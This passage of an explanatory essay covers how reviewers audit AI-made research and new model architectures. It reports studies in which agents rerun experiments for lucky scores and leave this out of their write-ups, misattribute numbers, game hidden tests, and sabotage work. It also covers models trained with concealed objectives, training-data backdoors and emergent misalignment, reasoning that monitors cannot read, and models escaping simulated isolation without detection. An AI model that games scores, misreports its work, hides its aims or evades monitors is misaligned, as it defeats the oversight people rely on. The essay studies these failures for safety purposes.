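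Search produced both Lion and the DiscoRL rule. People can read Lion but not the DiscoRL rule, mainly because the search that found Lion was limited to short programs, while the DiscoRL search could store its rule in a neural network. A laboratory can require its research agents to express the rules they find as short programs, though they may then miss rules that no short program can express. Without that requirement, the training recipe for a successor model could contain a component as opaque as the model.

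## How often reviewers find errors and sabotage in AI research

A reviewer who can read a design may still miss its flaws. In 2026 several teams measured how often people and AI systems find flaws in AI-made research. Nearly all of them tested reviewers on experiments, research code and written results, and only one tested them on architectures.

### Errors nobody planted

The research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique for improving a language model after pretraining. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) compared the results with a technique that people had published but neither model had seen. Fable's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the published technique's gain on a generous count, but it made training much slower.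 At similar training times, it achieved 15%.

The models' write-ups made the research look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their recorded reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns briefly, for some of the measurements, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described at length mechanisms that had very little effect, and barely credited the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a reviewer who only checked each sentence for accuracy might have found little to correct. Even though Owen and Bye could also read the models' reasoning, they concluded that a person would need to check all of the research carefully, which uses up much of the time the models were supposed to save.

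Rerunning a study can also reproduce its results exactly and still miss a flaw. The experiment that Salvaggio cites is reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it has seen before. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. They gave one of the agents' papers a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

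Kirgis and colleagues found no invented or misrepresented data, and the agents supplied code to reproduce every result. The worst problems were in the choice of experiments and in what the agents concluded from them. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal would work. Rerunning the code would have confirmed the numbers without revealing this mistake.

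The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but it listed the most damaging flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the stricter reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

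The human graders may have been biased, because they knew that AI had written the papers and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. They had also spent months on those questions, which few reviewers have done. Acceptance by ordinary reviewers is much weaker evidence, because in the NeurIPS test that Leike cited, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

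*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that covers the sciences. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to published or recent papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and scientific machine learning, and nine AI agents each wrote a paper on every follow-up. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work that no one had done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed.

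The check was strict. A paper failed if it missed a single item, although the agents had the rules in advance. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, the AI model that also had the best score. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) therefore had another company's model regrade 30 of the papers. It ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The failure rate therefore depends on the judge, but if the doubling held for all 135 papers, 93 would still fail.

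Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run. For example, a report might give a new architecture a benchmark score of 71.0 when the logs show that score for a larger version of the network. A reviewer who searched the logs for "71.0" would find it and accept the score. In the hand-checked sample, this kind of search accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers.

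A better automatic check compares the words around a number with the description of the run that produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built one that certified 85 numbers, and human readers agreed with 78 of those verdicts. But it could certify only about a quarter of the numbers they tested, and most of the rest were fine too. A reviewer could use it to clear part of a results table quickly, then check the rest by hand. None of these papers proposed a language model architecture, but a paper that did would report its results in the same kind of table.

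### Agents that play for the score

The lowest reported rate of cheating comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They had Claude agents invent training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery. The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Before training, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper, and an AI monitor compared the description with the code. Afterwards, a second monitor scanned the full record of each attempt, and Claude Opus 4.8 reread the flagged records.

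This process found cheating in 39 attempts (2.4%), which Chen and colleagues excluded. In 26 of the 39, the agent retrained an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, it made its training data imitate the benchmark or tried to mislead the AI reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard.

The 2.4% rate includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, and nobody knows how much they missed. The true rate would be 4.9% if they caught half of the cheating and 24% if they caught a tenth. Chen and colleagues write that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, which makes the lower figure more believable for this study but is little evidence about an agent that did try. Rates can also be quite different for other models and tasks. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often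 than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect the rate too.

On all ten behaviours, the top method that Chen and colleagues kept beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen. The methods they kept also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven behaviours for which 28 experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the researchers' best idea. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts.

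In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had brought the unfinished model's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This resembles the first step in a chain of models that each help train a stronger successor.

One of the study's safeguards, a capability check, could detect only large losses. A method was supposed to fail if it damaged the model's general abilities, but each test used only 200 or 300 questions, so a score had to drop by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points before the check could tell the drop from chance. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten reported methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them, and every method passed. Passing the check could rule out a collapse in abilities, but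 concluding that nothing had been lost would have been wrong, or at least unjustified.

Another group of alignment researchers studied the logs of its own automated runs to see what people overlook. In a typical run, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred results. In one run, the score climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge thought afterward that all the agents had stayed focused. The group then copied the agents' conversations at several points in the run and, in those copies, asked the agents what they were trying to achieve. One agent had given up on the public test and was optimizing directly for the hidden one. Another had decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and had submitted more than ten near-duplicates to exploit that noise.

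An agent could lie when asked such a question, so the group doesn't rely too heavily on the answers. A commenter suggested that the submissions were better evidence, since they record what the agents did. But the submissions got harder to read as the runs went on, because agents that had worked on a problem for a long time began to describe their work in a private shorthand that someone joining late could hardly follow.

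The researchers' expectations also made it harder for them to judge the runs. In a run on a more open-ended task, most agents ended up resubmitting the same text to a noisy AI judge, and the researcher dismissed the whole run. The questioning later revealed stretches of real work. The group suspects that people who ask an AI to analyse the logs mostly ask about what they already expect to find. Three case studies can't establish how common these problems are, but they suggest that a rising score and a satisfied researcher are weak evidence that a run went well.

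### Tests with known flaws

To measure how often reviewers find errors and sabotage, researchers have to plant the flaws or train the saboteurs themselves. If they only count the errors that reviewers find, no one knows how many were missed.

In January 2026 Anthropic tested the audit it performs on new models before release (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). The researchers prepared five versions of a Claude model, three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign. An automated auditing agent tested the models in a wide range of invented situations and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

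He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right one time in 32, so the result is unlikely to be luck, but five models are too few to give a precise success rate.

Working alone, the auditing agent exposed only one of the three. It had usually noticed the incriminating behaviour in individual transcripts, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of them into averages and a summary. All five models misbehaved in odd ways fairly often, which hid the signs of sabotage. Bowman found those signs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. One worry is that people facing a thousand experiments will depend on an agent's summary. This summary left out the evidence of sabotage even though it was honest, as far as anyone can tell.

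The saboteurs were an easy case because they had not been trained to hide what they did. They sometimes took openly destructive actions, and some wrote in their private reasoning that they meant to sabotage Anthropic. One such transcript is strong evidence that a model is a saboteur. A model that concealed its aims might leave no evidence except slightly poor work, which honest models also produce. If it could also recognise an audit, it might behave well until the audit was over. Treutlein and colleagues name both possibilities as limits of their test, and other audits have used models with hidden objectives for this reason.

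The test was harder than a real audit in one respect, because the benign versions behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases. If they had behaved as well as those models, the average scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs.

Reviewers have done less well with altered research code. On a 2026 benchmark of nine machine-learning codebases and altered versions of them, the best AI auditor and people with AI help both did better than chance at telling originals from altered versions, but neither could do it reliably. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, July 2026) reports the only test on architectures, a code-review study. After a warning that there might be a flaw, one of 14 reviewers found it, and in only one of the two models.

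The one-in-14 result doesn't establish how often experts find flaws in architectures. With so few people, the true rate for reviewers like these could plausibly be as high as a third. Most were doctoral students, and they had 15 minutes with the code before the warning and 5 minutes after it. Briglia and colleagues treat the result as qualitative evidence. The people who audited the altered codebases had about two hours and complained that this was too short. A laboratory choosing the architecture for its next large model could give engineers who know its code several weeks to review the design.

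In both studies, researchers also chose flaws that would be hard to find, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary mistakes. They may be better evidence about sabotage, since a saboteur would also choose flaws that are hard to find. The reviewers had some advantages they might not have at work. They knew that someone could have tampered with the code, and those in the architecture study had exactly the right files in front of them.

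The architecture study is a good reason not to approve a design after only a quick reading of its code. Rebuilding the network from a written description is probably the best defence, but the study doesn't show how well reviewers would have done if they had tried it.

AI auditors are also improving quickly, so measurements from early 2026 may already be out of date. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI systems find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, had found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July one model found 99% in papers with a single error each. At least some of this improvement probably carries over to AI research, although policy papers differ considerably from machine-learning code and the errors in a benchmark may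 not resemble sabotage. The 99% figure also leaves out false alarms, which affect how informative a reviewer's approval is.

### What a passed review is worth

Suppose that a research system submits 1,000 architectures, 10% of which are flawed, and that reviewers catch half of the flawed ones and wrongly flag 20% of the sound ones. These numbers are invented.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
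| Submitted | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by reviewers | 50 | 180 | 230 |
| Passed by reviewers | 50 | 720 | 770 |

Of the 770 designs that pass review, 50 are flawed, or about 6.5%. The review catches half the flawed designs, but nearly four in five of its flags are false alarms. Because those false alarms remove 180 sound designs, the share of designs that are flawed falls by less than half.

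For any review, the odds that a design that passes is flawed equal the odds before review multiplied by the share of flawed designs that pass, divided by the share of sound designs that pass. Here the odds start at 1 to 9 and the multiplier is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, which gives odds of about 1 to 14. If reviewers caught 90% of the flawed designs and still flagged 20% of the sound ones, only 1.4% of the designs that passed would be flawed. Cutting false alarms to 5% while still catching half the flawed designs would help much less, leaving 5.5% flawed. How far the laboratory can trust the designs it keeps therefore depends on how many flaws reviewers miss, since false alarms mostly lead it to reject good designs.

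A second review helps if the second group of reviewers makes different mistakes from the first. If its verdicts are independent of the first group's and just as accurate, 4.2% of the designs that pass both reviews are flawed. But if the second group misses the same flaws as the first, it catches none of the 50 remaining flawed designs. If it also wrongly flags 20% of the remaining sound designs, the flawed share is 8%, which is higher than after the first review alone.

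A pass is also weaker evidence that a design is sound if an agent can resubmit it. Several of the agents in these studies reran the same work until they got a better score by chance, and an agent could do something similar with a reviewer. If it can submit each design up to three times and the verdicts are independent, a flawed design has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once, and a sound one has a 99.2% chance. About 8.9% of the designs that eventually pass are then flawed, close to the 10% that were flawed before review. A laboratory can avoid much of this by counting every attempt and showing reviewers the earlier rejections.

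The estimate is least reliable for sabotage, because a saboteur would avoid the kinds of flaw that reviewers usually catch. Suppose 10% of designs were flawed, and reviewers caught only 10% of those but still flagged 20% of the sound ones. Then 11.1% of the designs that passed would be flawed, so a design that passed would be slightly more likely to be flawed than one that had not been reviewed. A laboratory that had tested its reviewers only on honest mistakes might not know this was happening.

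## What a design and training recipe reveal about the trained system

A reviewer who caught every flaw in an architecture and its training code would know how the system learns, but not what it has learned. A short learning algorithm can store more in a network's weights than anyone could read in a lifetime, and the human brain may already be an example of this.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the cortex, the part of the brain that handles most complex thought, is more or less one learning algorithm. It consists of about 100 million similar units and starts out random. The plan for the whole brain has to fit in the rather small genome. Yet people built from that plan have invented farming, science and rocket ships, none of which the genome describes. Byrnes expects someone will eventually build brain-like AGI along similar lines.

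### What the algorithm and the reward leave open

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers, as an essay in the magazine Asterisk explains. The learning part starts almost blank and builds a model of the world, which it uses to make plans and predict their results. The steering part is mostly fixed from birth and supplies the rewards. Humans and squirrels have learning parts with much the same structure, but their steering parts reward different things, so squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other.

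A fixed reward can't refer directly to something the system has yet to learn. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire may feel ashamed, but no gene can contain the concept "important scientist" or specify which neurons will represent it. To solve this, Byrnes proposes circuits he calls Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one response of the steering part from activity in the learning part. For example, a baby laughs when it senses a little danger but is basically safe, as in peekaboo. A circuit that has learned to predict the laughter can later respond to a joke. The neuroscience is far from settled, but any brain-like AGI would need some way to connect a fixed reward to learned concepts.

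Songbirds show roughly how much someone could infer from the reward. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, while certain neurons signal how close each note comes to the memory. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. A biologist who knew this rule perfectly could predict that the bird would copy an adult and would stop correcting itself during courtship, but couldn't predict any of the song's notes.

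An auditor with the source code of a brain-like AGI could work out what the system can sense and store, whether it plans ahead, whether it keeps learning in use, and which events earn reward directly. They might also notice a bad incentive, such as a reward the system could collect by tampering with a sensor. But they couldn't work out which concepts it would form, where in the network those concepts would be, what it would come to want because of them, or what it would be able to do a month later.

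The same gap exists in a program of a few lines. Suppose a program can either help a user or flatter them. It keeps an estimate of each action's reward, starting at 0.5 for both, and takes the action with the higher estimate, or helps if the estimates are equal. The reward is 1 if the user smiles and 0 otherwise. After each attempt, the program moves that action's estimate halfway towards the reward.

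One copy helps, gets a smile and raises its estimate for helping to 0.75. As long as helping keeps earning smiles, it will never flatter anyone. Another copy helps the user on a bad day, gets no smile and lowers its estimate for helping to 0.25. It then tries flattery, gets a smile and raises its estimate for flattery to 0.75. As long as flattery keeps working, it will never help again. The two copies have the same code and reward, so an auditor would have to look at the stored estimates to tell them apart. Two estimates are easy to check, but a brain-like AGI would have vastly more.

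Even a complete record of the system's experience might not show what it will develop. Byrnes points out that children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language. An auditor could read everything such a learner had seen and find no sign of the language it would invent.

### How long auditors might have

Byrnes also thinks auditors would have very little time. He guesses that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first brain-like AGI that does anything impressive to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. By his reading, *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

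He reasons that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which quickly takes them a long way but makes it unclear how to go beyond what people know. A brain-like AGI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get far past it.

A team of 30 would need a year to do thirty person-years of work. Agents that did as much as 5,000 people, as in Clymer's example, would need less than two working days, plus the time to train each version. Byrnes guesses that training a system to adult human level would take a couple of weeks. He estimates that the whole transition would take at most two years, and doesn't rule out that a single training run could cover all of it.

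If Byrnes is right, much of the evidence auditors hope to use would never exist. Leike's optimism depends on failures appearing while they are still small, and Clymer's handover depends on months of use. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before developers have finished testing, perhaps without even internal deployment. Test results could also go out of date, because the system might later figure out something it didn't understand during the test. Byrnes doesn't expect an early brain-like AGI to help much in checking its successors, because he thinks an AGI good enough to contribute to alignment research would find inventing superintelligence much easier.

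He concludes that people need to prepare safety methods and test procedures while the new paradigm still looks irrelevant. Developers could choose to go slowly, but he thinks this would realistically gain them only months.

The opposing view, which Byrnes associates with Paul Christiano, is that progress will be gradual. If a far more powerful approach existed, someone would probably have found it already, given how much money is at stake. Developers could also make up for an early system's weaknesses with speed, scale and many copies, so the system would be useful well before it matched a person. Auditors would then have years to learn from imperfect systems.

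Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rather rare in technologies with so much potential for profit, though he cites a few ideas that people could have had much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases. He also argues that progress can be gradual only if some obstacle is slow to remove, and he can't see what that obstacle would be. This is a weak argument about a machine that nobody has built, since engineers often meet obstacles they didn't foresee. Gradual progress seems the better default, but an auditor who wrongly relied on it would have no time to recover.

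Byrnes expects language models to remain helpful tools, like Google or PyTorch, and not to become autonomous researchers. He therefore disagrees with the many researchers who would say that language-model agents will discover any new paradigm, so that it arrives as part of a steady acceleration in AI research. Even if language models did make the discovery, he isn't sure he would care, because he wants to study what happens after the new paradigm arrives. He considers the world before it a lesser problem, which most alignment researchers are already working on.

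Byrnes's comparison with PyTorch has become less apt, because AI systems now do things that no programming library does. In 2026, language-model agents invented Context-First DeltaNet, and other agents found training methods that beat experienced researchers' ideas. Byrnes had also cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that remained unsolved despite a large reward, but a proof found with AI settled it that November.

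None of these results is a new paradigm for AI, and the two models that Epoch AI tested couldn't match a recent human training technique. Byrnes's larger claim, that language models will never reach superintelligence, is still open. By early 2026 he had stopped predicting that they would plateau. He reasoned that they could keep improving in some ways, as chess programs do, without ever matching the brain in others.

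His other reply matters more for auditing because it applies no matter who makes the discovery. Agents might document a brain-like design very well, but the documents still wouldn't include what the system learns from training.

One reader suggested an approach that would be easier to audit. A million copies of a language model could each gather a week of experience, and the developer could train the next model on that experience. Byrnes thinks the models would lock in their own mistakes and eventually get worse. If the approach did work, each generation would have fixed weights, which auditors could test before anyone used the model.

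### Training data that looks harmless

Language models already learn things that a reader of their training data wouldn't expect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on about 6,000 short coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without mentioning it. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

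A security expert could have found the flaws in the code but couldn't have predicted the result from them alone. In the comparison examples, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the assistant supplied it. A model trained on those examples didn't become malicious. The result seems to have depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) offers a partial explanation. A model can fit such data by becoming harmful only in the area the data covers or by becoming harmful in general. The general solution fits the data better and is more stable, so training tends to find it. Soligo et al. got the narrow solution by penalising changes in the model's other behaviour, but a developer would need to suspect a problem before adding such a penalty.

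Flawed rewards can have similar effects. Owain Evans, who worked on the insecure-code experiment, told 80,000 Hours about a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during its training at Anthropic. When Anthropic gave it real safety research to do, it tried to sabotage the work. An auditor who finds a loophole in a reward therefore can't assume that the model will learn only to exploit it.

Sometimes even an expert would find nothing wrong with the training data. Also in 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls, then had it write lists of numbers. They trained another copy of the original model on those lists. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and about 60% afterwards. They called the effect subliminal learning. The same method could also pass on malicious tendencies.

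Subliminal learning is a particular worry for successors, because developers now use AI to write training data. But it generally worked only when both models started from the same weights. A successor with a new architecture can't share its predecessor's starting weights, so it might be safer in this one respect than a successor with a familiar design.

Developers screen their training data, but *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

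Looking inside the trained network can reveal some of what the training data doesn't. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after harmful training and found internal patterns that resembled personas. One toxic persona had the strongest control over the misbehaviour. However, the researchers knew what had gone wrong before they looked, which an auditor usually wouldn't.

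### Four teams and a hidden objective

Anthropic tested the harder case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, which are programs that imitate human judgement and score a language model's answers during training. They wrote fictional documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, and taught the language model to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, along with new ones it read about in made-up news articles, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

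| Team | Access | Found the objective | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 hours by one researcher |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 11 hours (31 researcher-hours) |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 6 hours (10 researcher-hours) |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | No | Over 14 hours (over 70 researcher-hours) |

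A sparse autoencoder is a second network that helps people read the first. It rewrites the numbers inside a model, *h*, as a sum of patterns called features:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern, and each *f* measures how strongly its pattern is present. There may be thousands or millions of features, but nearly all the *f* values are zero at any moment, so a person can look at the few active features and check which texts activate them.

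The researcher who solved the puzzle for Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours. One of the features active on that sentence led the researcher to the fictional documents. Team 3 used a method that needs no access to the weights, writing the opening of a private note about what the model should remember not to mention and having the model continue it. The continuations referred to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when a fictional name that recurred in the data led them to the documents.

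All three successful teams needed the data. Only about one document in 10,000 was fictional, so someone who read 500 at random would have had a 5% chance of seeing at least one. The teams used the model's features or answers to work out where to look. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning could have done what Team 1 did with the autoencoder, though it could not replace every use of one. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the model's odd behaviours and never found their cause.

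Studying the architecture would not have helped the teams, since it was the same as an ordinary Claude model's. The result supports giving outside evaluators weights and training data, but a comparison of four teams with different sizes and backgrounds can't show how much each kind of access helps. The audit was also unrealistically easy in one way, because the training data included documents that explicitly stated the facts behind the objective. In the insecure-code experiment, the data contained no instructions to be malicious, so searching it would not have turned up anything comparable.

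### Whether the tools survive a new architecture

Researchers developed most of these tools on Transformers. A sparse autoencoder can in principle work on any network that represents information as lists of numbers, though someone has to train a new one for each model.

The tools have carried over fairly well to designs with a memory of fixed size. In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tried several on Mamba, a state-space model that compresses what it has read much as linear attention does, and most of them worked. In a 2025 paper, Junxuan Wang, Xuyang Ge and others compared autoencoder features from Mamba and a Transformer and found that most were similar. They also found that Mamba tended to write information about a word into its memory one position later, so someone who looked where a Transformer would store it could easily miss it.

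Hybrid models mix attention layers with state-space or similar layers. In 2025 Felix Michalak and Steven Abreu switched off the attention layers in several hybrids and found that the models could no longer retrieve facts from a text. The old method of switching off a part to see what fails evidently still works on these designs.

This is encouraging for architectures like Context-First DeltaNet, but all of these models learned to predict human text, which may be why their features look alike. A brain-like AGI would learn differently and keep changing. Suppose an auditor trains a small classifier to detect planned deception from the system's internal activity. If the system later reorganised its concepts, the classifier might stop working without warning. Thought Assessors would have the same problem, and Byrnes's solution is for them to keep learning too. An auditor could keep retraining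 the classifier, but would need a steady supply of examples in which they already knew whether the system was planning a deception.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Current language models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering a hard question. This often gives auditors something easier to read than the models' internal numbers. Chains of thought exposed Owen and Bye's models and some of the saboteurs that Anthropic trained.

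*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the text a model writes while reasoning can be so informative. In a Transformer, information passes upwards through a fixed stack of layers, and the result can return to the bottom only as a written token. If the stack allows 100 steps in a row and a problem needs 1,000, the model has to spread the work over at least ten tokens. The paper argues that severe harms would probably take long planning of this kind, and that some of the planning would have to pass through text that people can monitor. It also warns that this opportunity for monitoring is fragile and asks developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

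A looped Transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, can weaken the limit by running the same layers several times before it writes each token. With four passes, the 100 steps become 400, and the same problem needs only three tokens. In 2025 Wenquan Lu and colleagues examined an openly available looped model while it did arithmetic. They found only limited signs of readable intermediate results, and what they saw depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method.

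Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Greenblatt responded that, if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 warning, replied that the depth of current frontier models, including Astra, was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

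In OpenAI's tests, Astra's reasoning contained less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. But Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts that looping is the cause, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so needs to write out less reasoning.

According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra, without writing out its reasoning, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model AISI had tested could solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes. If Pachocki's figure is right, greater depth probably explains only part of this increase. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports this interpretation. It reports that some architectural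 changes improved unwritten reasoning, but so did getting better at predicting text.

The training recipe can also affect how well a model controls what it writes in its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models were bad at following instructions about the content of their reasoning. By December, AISI found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can both increase this control.

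AISI also tested a monitor that saw a model's actions but not its reasoning, which is roughly what an auditor would have if the reasoning became unreadable. The models' task was to escape from simulated isolated environments. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts carried out by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of the trials, so about 16% of all trials ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

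Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

Depth is one safety-relevant property that a reviewer can read directly from an architecture. A laboratory could count the steps a new design can take between written tokens and reject any design that exceeds a set limit. It would still have to measure how much a trained model could do within that limit. Outsiders can't easily count the steps for Astra, because they know about its architecture mainly from press reports and Pachocki's reply.

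## How far AI assistance and machine-checked proof extend human review

Reviewers of an AI-made design can use other AI systems to look for flaws, and for some claims they can use a program that checks proofs. Mathematicians have the most experience with both, because AI systems now regularly produce important mathematical results that no person found.

### Proofs that people received and then digested

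In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open for well over a decade. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

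Four researchers who had settled a special case that August then read the proof, sent PSI comments and wrote a shorter version for other experts. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) admitted that he did not yet understand the proof, but he believed it because Lean had certified it and other experts had read and understood it. He had reason to be careful, since he had blogged in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

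Later that month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Researchers had wanted for decades to do this without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. According to the three researchers' account, quoted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They said they verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), another paper on graph algorithms from the same month, already cites their paper.

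Both cases support the view that people can check what they didn't invent, but the people involved had almost ideal backgrounds. The mathematician Andreas Thom had a similar advantage when OpenAI settled a long-standing question in group theory by proving that non-sofic groups exist. A crucial step used his earlier work with Gábor Kun. In *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, Thom (2026) recalls explaining the ideas online within days and then writing a follow-up paper with Kun.

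Other proofs have been much harder to understand. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and the next day Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people seemed to have understood almost none of them. One paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It used a strange recursive construction where she had expected something more natural. She asked Astra what one component was meant to guarantee, and it assembled an answer from statements scattered throughout the paper. Lean had certified the proof, so she could be fairly sure the theorem was true without understanding why.

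*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers for errors within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), and another 14 proofs soon needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics.

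### What a proof checker guarantees

A formal proof is a list of statements. Under the definition that Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, attributes to David Hilbert, each statement must be an axiom or follow from two earlier ones in a fixed way:

1. A
2. If A, then B
3. Therefore B

A program can check line 3 without using the meanings of A and B. Suppose A is "the system passed every test" and B is "the system is safe". The deduction is valid, but line 2 is an assumption that someone still has to defend.

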